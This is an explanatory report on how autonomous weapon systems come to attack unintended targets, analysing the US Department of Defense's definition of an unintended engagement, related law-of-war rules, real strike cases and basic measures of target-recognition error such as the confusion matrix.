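# Unintended engagements and collateral damage in autonomous weapon systems: definitions and measurement

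## How an autonomous weapon comes to attack something

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Engaging a target means using force against it, as when a gun fires at it or a drone dives into it and explodes. Some autonomous weapons have been in service for decades, mostly against missiles and radars. Newer ones carry cameras and software that recognises objects in images. Nobody confirms the individual target before the attack, so the people who build, buy and command these weapons need to know in advance how often the weapons will hit something other than the intended target. American policy calls this an unintended engagement, which in short means an attack on persons or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Collateral damage is the incidental harm that an attack on one thing does to civilians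 and civilian objects near it. It is a separate matter with its own methods of estimation.

The definition in the first sentence comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call it the most commonly cited definition but add that none is universally accepted. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same words, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). Britain used to define the term much more narrowly. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons, according to Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It has since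 softened that wording. A United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that follows the American one but adds the condition that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that this condition excludes much, because a system built only to hit objects can also kill people, for instance when debris falls on a town.

President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A draft by Lundgren and Wood dated November 2026 still quotes the 2023 wording.

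### Who selects the target

A soldier with a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, puts the sight on a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires. The missile then steers itself, but the soldier has already chosen the tank. A Department of Defense directive defines this as a semi-autonomous weapon system, meaning one that its users intend to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The category also includes missiles that lock on after launch. Their seekers switch on late in the flight and home in on what they find within their field of view, called the "acquisition basket". The selected target may not be the only object there, and the directive requires the crew's tactics and procedures only to "maximize the probability" that it is. The missile can therefore still hit something that no human selected.

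The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on many warships, protects the ship against missiles that have got past the outer defences. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers five kilometres in under twenty seconds, which leaves a sailor little time to examine each radar track. The crew can therefore switch the gun to automatic. Its computer then selects approaching objects by their speed and course and fires at them, though the crew can stop it if they have time. Under US Department of Defense definitions, this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, which is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles and attack only equipment,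 not people.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars in this way since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The people who launch a weapon like this choose the area and the type of target, and the weapon then selects the particular radar, which may be one that nobody knew about at launch. Not all loitering munitions select their own targets. Operators largely piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive.

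Under the directive, an operator has selected a target only if the choice is at least as narrow as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of that model is selecting its own targets. Just Security describes a case between these two, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers them.

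An observer can't always tell from the hardware whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones can apparently run a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to engage. In practice, then, their users run them as semi-autonomous weapons. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer denies. Anyone measuring errors should test a weapon in a given mode of use, since the same drone will make different mistakes depending on whether a human confirms each target.

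The definition also covers older weapons than public debate suggests. Lundgren and Wood point out that missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions and even landmines fit it. A separate clause exempts mines from the Pentagon's directive.

### Weapons and decision-support systems

Much of the military software used in targeting does not fire weapons. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, perhaps after sorting through drone video and intercepted signals, and a human then decides whether to attack and with what weapon. The Department of Defense's directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover this software. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

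That boundary may not hold. The same Bloomberg story describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that when software runs the kill chain (the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it), the chain should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

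The distinction still matters because it shows where an error enters. Suppose that targeting software lists a family's house as a command post, an officer accepts the entry, and a guided bomb flies to the exact coordinates. The bomb worked as designed, so testing it would not have revealed the problem. Evaluators of decision support therefore have to examine the software together with the people who rely on it, including how often they reject a bad proposal. With an autonomous weapon, the recognition error and the attack occur in the same machine, with no officer between them.

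### From activation to effect

An engagement by a weapon that searches for its own target runs through seven steps, though a simple sensor may merge several of them and usage differs over the names. (The American directive, for instance, defines target selection as the *identification* of a target for engagement.)

The process begins with activation, when a commander decides to launch the weapon and sets its limits, such as attacking only air-defence radars in a given area for the next forty minutes. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon finish its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or request further input from an operator. The typical error at this step is to set bad limits, because the intelligence is out of date, the search area includes a road full of refugees, or the permitted target type is too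 broad. The weapon can then attack something it should not, even if every later step works as designed. A weapon can also stray outside sound limits, for example when an enemy feeds it false navigation signals.

The next step is detection, in which a sensor registers that something stands out from the background. The sensor can raise a false alarm on a warm rock or a reflection off the sea, and it can miss an object that is there. Missing a bystander may be worse than missing a target and losing the chance to attack it, because neither software nor an operator can hold fire for people whom no sensor has picked up.

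At the classification step, the software assigns the object to a category, such as lorry, tank or person. According to Outlook India's summary of the ICRC's account, sensors measure characteristics such as heat, movement, shape and speed, and the system compares them with a predefined target profile. The error at this step is misclassification, which can happen because the profile describes the target only by such characteristics, and other things may share them. A bus may have roughly the same outline and heat as a troop carrier, and an enemy can deliberately build a decoy to match the profile.

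After an object has been classified as a tank, identification determines whose tank it is. For a person, identification includes determining whether he is a combatant and whether he is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. A mistake in identification can lead to fratricide (an attack on one's own or allied forces) or to an attack on someone whom the law protects. The term "misidentification" is broader. It means taking a person or object for something it is not, and covers errors of both classification and identification, by machines and humans alike. Many weapons have little means of identifying anything. If both sides own the same model of radar, a munition that homes on its signal may have no way to tell the two sides' radars apart. The limits that the commander set on its search area at activation, rather than identification, then keep it from attacking the friendly one.

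Selection is choosing which of the qualifying objects to attack. At this step, the weapon may pick an object outside the group that the operator authorised. Where a human chooses, a confusing display may lead them to approve the wrong object. People and software can also share the choice. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, while the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard software even after losing the radio link.

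The weapon then fires at the target or dives into it. Seconds or minutes may have passed since selection, and a car may have pulled up beside the missile launcher. An error occurs at this stage if the attack goes ahead after the grounds for it have lapsed. This can happen because no sensor was still observing the target or because the operator's order to stop came too late. Errors here also include malfunctions.

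The last stage is the weapon's effect. The warhead may miss, or it may hit the intended target and throw fragments into the house next door. Either can happen even if the system recognized the target correctly.

An autonomous weapon attacks a bystander's lorry as a target only if the lorry is in the search area, the sensor detects it, the software misidentifies and selects it, and nobody calls the attack off. A commander who chooses an area without civilian traffic can therefore prevent as many wrong attacks as an engineer who improves the software. For the same reason, the rate of wrong attacks in use cannot be worked out from the software's error rate alone.

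### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the states party to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to let an expert group develop an instrument within two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). For now, the general law of war governs these weapons. Its three rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 member states. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though American military manuals contain versions of the same rules.

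The principle of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. That last condition is hard to build into a fixed target profile, because a bridge or a lorry can be a lawful target one day and a civilian object the next without any change in its appearance. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military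 objective.

An attack that harms civilians can still be lawful, but the proportionality rule sets a limit. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the rule applies to what the attacker could expect beforehand, not to the number of dead afterwards. The Protocol gives no figure for "excessive".

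Article 57 covers precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. It is not obvious how to meet that last duty with a munition that has been circling for an hour out of radio contact. Either the munition's sensors must detect the change, or the commander must set limits so tight that a relevant change is unlikely.

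### Three questions about one attack

After an attack goes wrong, people tend to ask whether the weapon hit the right thing, what else it harmed, and whether the attack was lawful. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A missile that destroys the ammunition depot its crew aimed at and also kills a passing cyclist hit the right thing but caused collateral damage, and the attack may well have been lawful. A drone that dives into an inflatable decoy hit the wrong thing and may have hurt nobody. If a commander deliberately sends a weapon against a market and it works as intended, the attack is a crime but involves no targeting error.

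An officer may also attack the wrong thing without breaking any rule, for example if he makes every feasible check and then strikes a bus that he reasonably took for a troop carrier. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Whether the same allowance extends to a commander who relied on a machine's classification presumably depends on what he knew about its error rate, which is one reason measuring that rate matters outside engineering.

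A strike in Ukraine shows how much an investigator needs to know to answer all three questions. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station and onboard software then chose the specific object to strike, probably the propane tanks. The three deaths partly answer the question about harm. Whether the drone attacked the right thing depends on what its operators wanted. If they meant to hit the station, the software only chose the aim point, but if they meant to hit a vehicle parked there, it chose the wrong object. An investigator cannot tell which they intended from the wreckage, which contained a commercial Nvidia computer. Whether the attack was lawful depends on other facts, above all whether the station was a military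 objective that day and what the operators had done to find out.

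## Deciding whether an engagement was unintended

The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is hard to classify because outsiders don't know what the operators meant to hit. The American definition of an unintended engagement depends on the same fact. In the glossary of its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense defines the term as using force on "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend" as targets of American military operations. The definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. (Rules of engagement are orders that state when and against whom a force may use its weapons.)

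This works well enough for a drone that dives into a tractor, but it helps much less with an enemy tank that nobody knew about or a house that an officer attacked by mistake.

### The definition phrase by phrase

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic (working by impact or explosion) or non-kinetic (such as jamming). An automatic jammer that blocks an ambulance service's radios has therefore used force on the wrong object, even though it broke nothing. The weapon does have to use force, however. If a drone's software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and the operator calls off the dive in time, no engagement took place. An evaluator should still record the event, since it shows what the software would have done unsupervised. The definition also excludes failures to engage, such as a ship's gun not firing at an incoming missile, even if the crew die as a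 result.

"Persons or objects" includes not only civilians but also friendly troops, decoys and even lawful enemy targets that the commander wanted to spare. If a colonel orders his force to leave a bridge standing because he needs it tomorrow, and a munition destroys it, the engagement was unintended even though the bridge may have been a military objective. Each unintended engagement counts once, whether the target is an empty lorry or a full bus, so the count by itself is a poor guide to how many people died.

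Under the clause on collateral damage, an attack that hits the right target still counts as an unintended engagement if it does too much harm around that target. A commander's limit on such harm is often stricter than the law's. Suppose the law would tolerate some civilian deaths to destroy a missile launcher, but the commander's order permits none, and one passer-by dies. Only zero deaths would be consistent with both the law and the order, so this seems to be an unintended engagement, though perhaps a lawful one. The clause also appears to concern the harm that actually occurred, whereas the legal rule of proportionality concerns the harm the attacker expected.

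### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense published its first definition of "unintended engagement" in November 2012. It covered force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" that "human operators" had not meant to attack. The clause on collateral damage was worded as it is today. A 2017 amendment updated only titles and references, and its definition matches the one that the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, quoted the week after the original came out.

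The 2023 version replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against", and "human operators" with "commanders or operators". Dropping "human" made no difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that a Pentagon official called the whole revision "a clarification, not a major change".

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, was more concerned about the word "against". In a review of the new directive, it argued that the definition now seems to cover only force used on unintended targets, where it used to cover any unintended harm. On this reading, the department would try to avoid a weapon that targeted a civilian but not one that harmed civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that the department wanted instead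 to broaden the definition, so that "anything that is targeted, that wasn't designed to be targeted" would count as unintended.

Each side is partly right. A munition that dived at a school bus and failed to explode might have damaged nothing, so the old wording arguably left it out. The new wording includes it, which helps people learn from near misses. Human Rights Watch's example is weaker than it looks because the organisation omits the definition's clause on collateral damage. Under that clause, damage to a water main still counts if it goes beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It is less clear whether an evaluator must include knock-on harm, such as illness in a town that has lost its water supply.

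The change probably matters most for an ordinary miss. Suppose a missile aimed at a tank falls short and wrecks a barn. Under the 2012 wording, this is an unintended engagement because the missile damaged an object that the operator did not intend as a target. Under the 2023 wording, the answer depends on whether "against" refers to what the operator aimed at or what the missile struck. If it means what the operator aimed at, the barn is collateral damage, and the miss counts as an unintended engagement only if that damage was unacceptable. Two evaluators could therefore report different numbers of unintended engagements from the same test, so they need to agree beforehand on how to record misses.

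### Failure, and what it means to minimise it

The directive's stated purpose is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its glossary defines "failure" as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If a decoy fools a missile's seeker, the missile has failed under this definition even if every component worked.

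Many failures do not cause an unintended engagement. A munition that loses its satellite signal and ditches in the sea has failed, and so has one that hits the correct tank but does not explode. A weapon's overall reliability therefore does not show how often it makes unintended engagements. A weapon with strict criteria for attacking could be unreliable and still hardly ever attack the wrong target.

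In 2023 the department added a sentence on what minimising failure means. Designers and commanders must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they need not reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in his annotation of the new text that "Zero failures is not expected" (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

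Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be the right answer for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. That is an argument for banning those weapons, but it does not settle how an evaluator should judge a weapon that a state has permitted.

The directive does not define "acceptable" numerically. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre notes that this duty was new in 2023 and expects it to help settle how safe a weapon must be. The 2023 revision also requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as anticipated, where previously they had to "ensure" it. Both Scharre and Human Rights Watch regard this as a weaker requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite series of tests can guarantee how a weapon will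 behave somewhere it has never been tested.

"Acceptable" can describe either the collateral damage from a single attack or the rate of unintended engagements across many attacks. The commander accepts collateral damage up to a limit for each attack, and an attack that exceeds the limit is an unintended engagement. The department decides what rate of unintended engagements to accept. If a commander's limit is two bystanders and 3 attacks out of 200 exceed it, the rate is 1.5%. Deciding whether that rate is acceptable is separate from setting the limit of two, and different people usually make the two decisions.

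### Eight cases

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition with an order to attack enemy tanks of one model in a certain valley for the next forty minutes. The first five rows of the table describe things the munition might attack. In the last three rows, an operator picks the target and fires a guided missile. The two right-hand columns show whether each engagement was unintended under two readings of "intend". The word may cover only particular objects that someone picked out, or everything that fits the order.

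| What happens | Unintended, if intent covers only objects that someone picked out? | Unintended, if intent covers everything that fits the order? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The munition takes a tractor for a tank | Yes | Yes |
| It attacks an enemy tank of the right model that nobody knew was there | Yes | No |
| It attacks a tank of the right model whose crew is surrendering | Yes | Yes, if the order excludes crews that surrender |
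| It attacks an inflatable decoy | Yes | Yes, because a decoy is not a tank |
| It attacks a friendly tank of the same model | Yes | Yes, because the order was to attack enemy tanks |
| The missile destroys the tank that the operator picked and kills more bystanders than the commander accepted | Yes, under the clause on collateral damage | Yes, under the clause on collateral damage |
| The missile misses the tank and wrecks a barn | Only if the damage is unacceptable, assuming "against" refers to the aim | Only if the damage is unacceptable, assuming "against" refers to the aim |
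| The missile destroys a house that the operator wrongly believed to be an enemy command post | No | Yes |

For an autonomous weapon, intent has to cover a class of objects. If it covered only objects that someone had picked out, every attack by the munition would be unintended, even one on an enemy tank that the commander hoped it would find, because the munition finds its own targets. The Pentagon would then have written a procedure for approving weapons that can only make unintended attacks. The definition's wording allows intent to cover a class, because it refers to the targets of "U.S. military operations" and not to the target of a particular shot.

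The results are reversed for the house that the operator mistook for a command post. If intent attaches to particular objects, the engagement was intended, because he chose that house and hit it. But his orders were to attack command posts, and the house wasn't one, so the engagement was unintended if intent covers whatever fits the order.

An investigator should therefore use the same reading for autonomous weapons and human-approved strikes. Otherwise, a force that wanted a low count of unintended engagements could judge its autonomous weapons by the order, which excludes the unknown tank, and its human-approved strikes by the operator's choice, which excludes the house, and each decision would look reasonable on its own. The Pentagon official's remark about something that "wasn't designed to be targeted" fits the reading based on the order, but the directive does not state that reading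 explicitly.

When evaluators judge intent by the order, they need to consider what the object actually is, not just whether it matches the target description in the munition's software. A tractor with the right outline and heat may match that description perfectly, but nobody would call the attack on it intended. Evaluators therefore establish the object's true identity (the ground truth) independently of the weapon.

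Some conditions are also left unstated. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and a commander who orders an attack on tanks presumably means to obey it. But the munition may be unable to recognise a white cloth on a gun barrel as a sign of surrender. If the commander knows this and launches anyway, he can foresee an attack on a surrendering crew but does not intend one. Similarly, a commander may know that about one attack in fifty will hit a tractor without intending to hit one. The definition counts both kinds of attack as unintended, even though the commander could foresee them.

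An attack on a decoy is the least troubling case in the table, since it may harm nobody. It still belongs in the count, because whatever made the munition mistake an inflatable decoy for a tank might also make it mistake a bus for one. Listing decoys separately would help testers, because a large number of attacks on decoys could otherwise hide a small number of attacks on people.

The practical remedy is to write down the order before activation, including the target type, the area, the time limit and anything the weapon must not attack. Evaluators can then compare each object attacked with the written order. Without it, they have to ask the commander afterwards what he meant, and his account may be unreliable if the weapon has just destroyed a friendly tank.

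### Whose intent counts

The 2012 definition mentioned only operators, but the 2023 version also includes commanders. The addition makes sense because operators don't always choose the target. A missile crew does, but the person who launches a loitering munition may do little more than press a button after a commander has chosen the target type and area.

The directive's phrase "commanders or operators did not intend" leaves unclear what happens when the two disagree. Suppose a commander orders an attack on radars north of a river. The operator notices a signal to the south and extends the search area on his own initiative, and the munition destroys a radar there. The operator intended this, but the commander did not. The engagement was unintended if the phrase requires only one of them to lack intent, but intended if it requires both to. Since operators act on a commander's authority, the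 commander's order seems the better standard. The directive supports this reading because it mentions the "commander's intent", but not the operator's, when it limits collateral damage.

If an operator commits a deliberate crime by sending a drone into a market against orders, the engagement is unintended on the broader reading, because his commander did not intend it. An investigator may want to record it that way. But an engineer learns nothing about the weapon from the attack, so it does not belong in an estimate of how often the drone misidentifies targets.

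When software proposes or starts an attack, the operator's intent is harder to determine. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates AI starting actions while a human monitors, and adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If an operator watches twenty attacks and has a few seconds to stop each one, his failure to object does not show that he intended to hit every target. The only definite intent may then be the commander's, as expressed in the limits he set beforehand.

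The same difficulty arises when a radio link fails. The 2012 directive prohibited a semi-autonomous drone from selecting its own targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version omits that sentence, although a drone designed to select its own targets in this situation would no longer fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Scharre stresses that any weapon with an autonomous mode now counts as autonomous for the purpose of review. If a fault switches a drone into such a mode and it attacks something, the operator's last selection is still the right measure of what he intended.

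An enemy might also take over a weapon and turn it on its owners. Read literally, the definition of an unintended engagement covers this, but the directive lists interference by "unauthorized parties" as a separate danger. Counting hijackings separately seems sensible, because testers need to attack the software to prevent them, but need to show the weapon a variety of objects to prevent misidentification.

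### Positive identification and cases of doubt

Investigators can use the definition of an unintended engagement to classify an attack afterwards. Soldiers also need a rule for deciding whether to fire. American forces use positive identification, which their targeting instructions describe as reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. Rules of engagement commonly require positive identification before an attack.

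Positive identification concerns what the attacker believed and on what evidence, while whether an engagement was unintended depends on what the object really was, so the two can differ. An officer may have good evidence that a lorry carries ammunition, fire, and find that it carried flour. Another may fire on a guess and hit a real ammunition lorry. The second officer broke the rule on positive identification, even though he didn't attack the wrong thing, and a unit that rewards him for the result will eventually attack the wrong thing too.

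On 29 August 2021, American drone operators in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bombing for the Islamic State. Their missile killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The US Air Force's inspector general later called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. The weapon was not autonomous, and it hit the car its operators had chosen. If an engagement counts as intended whenever the weapon hits the chosen object, this strike was intended, even though the operators were wrong about the driver.

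If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, the law requires the attacker to presume that they are. Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that they are not contributing to military action.

States disagree about how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed to be a civilian. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that this presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The revised manual told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected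 unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

It is unclear how to apply any of these rules to a munition that encounters its target an hour after launch. The presumption depends on a person looking at the object and feeling unsure, and here nobody is looking. The nearest equivalent is to make the software hold fire whenever its confidence score falls below a set level. That only helps if the score reflects how often the software is right, and someone has to measure whether it does. Mistakes made with high confidence will still pass any threshold. The commander can also act on doubt before launch, for example by refusing to launch into an area when he does not know whether civilians have left.

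The presumption protects only civilians and civilian objects, so it does not cover friendly vehicles. To protect friendly vehicles, commanders rely on reserved areas, radio transponders, orders to hold fire and the general requirement of positive identification.

### Terms in other states and at the UN

Few texts from outside the United States define an unintended engagement. The ICRC says the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. If so, the user can intend to strike only a class of targets, which supports the reading of the US definition that relies on the order.

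The ICRC draws a stricter conclusion from it. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and another on those that target people. It wants states to limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, and to restrict where, for how long and on what scale they operate. A tank is military by nature, but a lorry or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use. Under these limits, a commander could not send a munition to hunt for lorries, but several of the hard cases in the table could still occur, including the friendly tank and the surrendering crew.

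Britain has no published equivalent of the American definition of an unintended engagement. Its policy requires human involvement appropriate to the context, and Britain judges attacks by the ordinary law of targeting, including its own statement on substantial doubt. NATO's agreed vocabulary defines identification as characterising a detected object accurately enough to support high-confidence decisions, including decisions to fire. NATO's 2021 principles for using AI require members to be able to detect and avoid "unintended consequences" and to switch off systems that show "unintended behaviour". The Pentagon's AI principles, which its directive repeats, contain nearly the same phrases. These phrases cover much more than unintended engagements. A drone that circles a village for an hour longer than planned shows unintended behaviour even if it attacks nothing.

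The 2019 report of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons used the American term "unintended engagements" without defining it. The report listed the risk of such engagements alongside loss of control and acquisition by terrorists, and treated the risk of civilian casualties separately. In 2023 the group agreed by consensus that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A commander has to record these same details if anyone is to judge afterwards whether an attack was intended.

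In early September 2026, the group held its last session before the treaty's review conference. Its definition of lethal autonomous weapons would be a poor basis for counting errors because it includes the condition about loss of life, and a munition that destroys an empty ambulance has attacked the wrong object even if nobody dies. In November, states agreed to let an expert group develop an instrument, which may well contain duties to prevent attacks on the wrong objects. Compliance will be hard to check unless the text also specifies whose intent, or whose order, determines which objects are wrong.

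### Whether the definition excuses human error

The case of the house suggests a serious criticism of treating an engagement as intended whenever the weapon hits the target an officer chose. Attacks on houses chosen by mistake would not be counted, so a force could bomb a dozen family homes because of bad intelligence and truthfully report no unintended engagements.

Decision-support software makes this problem worse. Suppose the same image-recognition program runs in an autonomous drone and in a system that proposes targets to an officer, and in both it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. If the drone attacks the bus, the engagement counts as unintended. If the officer glances at the proposal, approves it and launches a missile, the engagement counts as intended because he chose the target, even though the software made the same mistake and the passengers die in both cases. Anyone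 who compared the two systems by their counts of unintended engagements would conclude that human approval had eliminated the error.

Defenders of the definition can argue that it suits the directive's purpose, which is to set policy for designing, testing and using weapons. An engineer trying to fix a seeker learns little from cases where an intelligence officer misjudged a house. Other rules cover the officer's error, since the law requires him to verify the target and the military can investigate his decision and punish negligence. Counting both kinds of error together would make it harder to see whether the remedy is a better sensor or better intelligence.

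The glossary also suggests that the drafters did not mean to exclude people's mistakes, because its list of causes of failure begins with human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The definition clearly covers an operator who selects the wrong one of two vehicles because of a cluttered display, since he did not intend to attack the one he hit. It is less clear whether the definition covers an operator who selects the vehicle he wanted but is wrong about what it is.

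The criticism therefore applies to only one reading of the definition. If evaluators compare the object attacked with the order, an attack on a family home that an officer mistook for a command post is unintended, and so is the attack on the school bus, whoever approved it. The directive allows this comparison but doesn't require it. For each attack, it is safest to record both whether the weapon hit the object that someone selected, if anyone did, and whether that object was what the order described. Engineers can then assess the weapon separately, while the officer's mistake stays on record for everyone else.

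A strike in the Iranian city of Minab shows why both facts matter. NDTV describes a Pentagon investigation into an attack on an elementary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The attack killed an estimated 120 children, and NDTV's account does not link it to an autonomous weapon. If the attackers aimed at the base and the weapon missed, the guidance may have been at fault, but if somebody had listed the school as part of the base, the weapon may have worked perfectly. Under a narrow reading of intent, only the first case would count as a possible unintended engagement, although the children's deaths would be an error in either case.

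### The review ordered in 2026

The Pentagon may still change these definitions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. As of early December 2026, no replacement was publicly known, so the 2023 wording remained the latest known version.

The memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject, is mostly about adopting AI faster. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The memorandum does not mention unintended engagements or call for redefining them. It requires the military's AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Reliability, for instance, means performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions".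 This definition cannot settle the hard cases in the table, because someone still has to say what the commander required of the munition when it encountered a tank that nobody knew was there.

Just Security argued in July 2026 that the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons needed an update, not an overhaul. The same may be true of its definition of an unintended engagement. The Pentagon could add one sentence stating that intent covers any object that actually fits the description in the commander's order, and another explaining how to treat a miss.

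The department's ordinary rules let a directive stand for up to ten years, as Human Rights Watch notes, and the 2012 definition lasted more than a decade. The yearly reviews the memorandum requires would let the department correct the wording sooner, but they could also make figures from different years hard to compare. Replacing "resulting in damage to" with "against", for example, changed how the definition treats an ordinary miss. Anyone who publishes a rate of unintended engagements should therefore state which version of the definition they used. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some rules that matter to evaluators may never become public.

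## Measuring how often a system misidentifies what it sees

Evaluators can count misidentifications only if they know what each object was. To test recognition software, they usually run it on images that someone has labelled with their contents and that the developers did not use to train it. They then compare the software's output with the labels.

The labels can be wrong too. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition (the military term for software that finds and classifies targets in sensor data), describes them as expert opinion and not absolute truth. An analyst labelling thermal images may know from satellite positioning where the test crew parked each tank, but he still has to judge which pixels belong to a tank when its exhaust has heated the ground or a bush hides one side. He may have no record of a lorry that drove past the test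 site. If he labels that lorry as a tank and the software also reports a tank, the test counts the software's mistake as a correct answer.

### The confusion matrix

Testers enter the results in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true kind of object and a column for each possible report. This invented example covers 500 images, each showing one vehicle.

| True kind | Reported as tank | Reported as army lorry | Reported as civilian vehicle | Not reported | Total |
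| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tank | 84 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Army lorry | 6 | 74 | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicle | 3 | 21 | 261 | 15 | 300 |

*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) explains that, in a matrix of any size, each row shows how the software reported objects of one true kind, and each column shows what the objects given one kind of report really were. If the commander's order permits attacks on tanks and army lorries, the dangerous errors are the 24 civilian vehicles that the software reported as either, and testers can then calculate the usual rates.

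| Measure | Formula | Result in this test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of detection | targets reported as any kind of target ÷ all targets | 174 ÷ 200 = 87% |
| Probability of correct classification | targets reported as the right kind ÷ targets detected | 158 ÷ 174 = 91% |
| False-positive rate | non-targets reported as targets ÷ all non-targets | 24 ÷ 300 = 8% |
| False discovery rate | non-targets reported as targets ÷ everything reported as a target | 24 ÷ 198 = 12% |
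| Accuracy | objects reported as the right kind ÷ all objects | 419 ÷ 500 = 84% |

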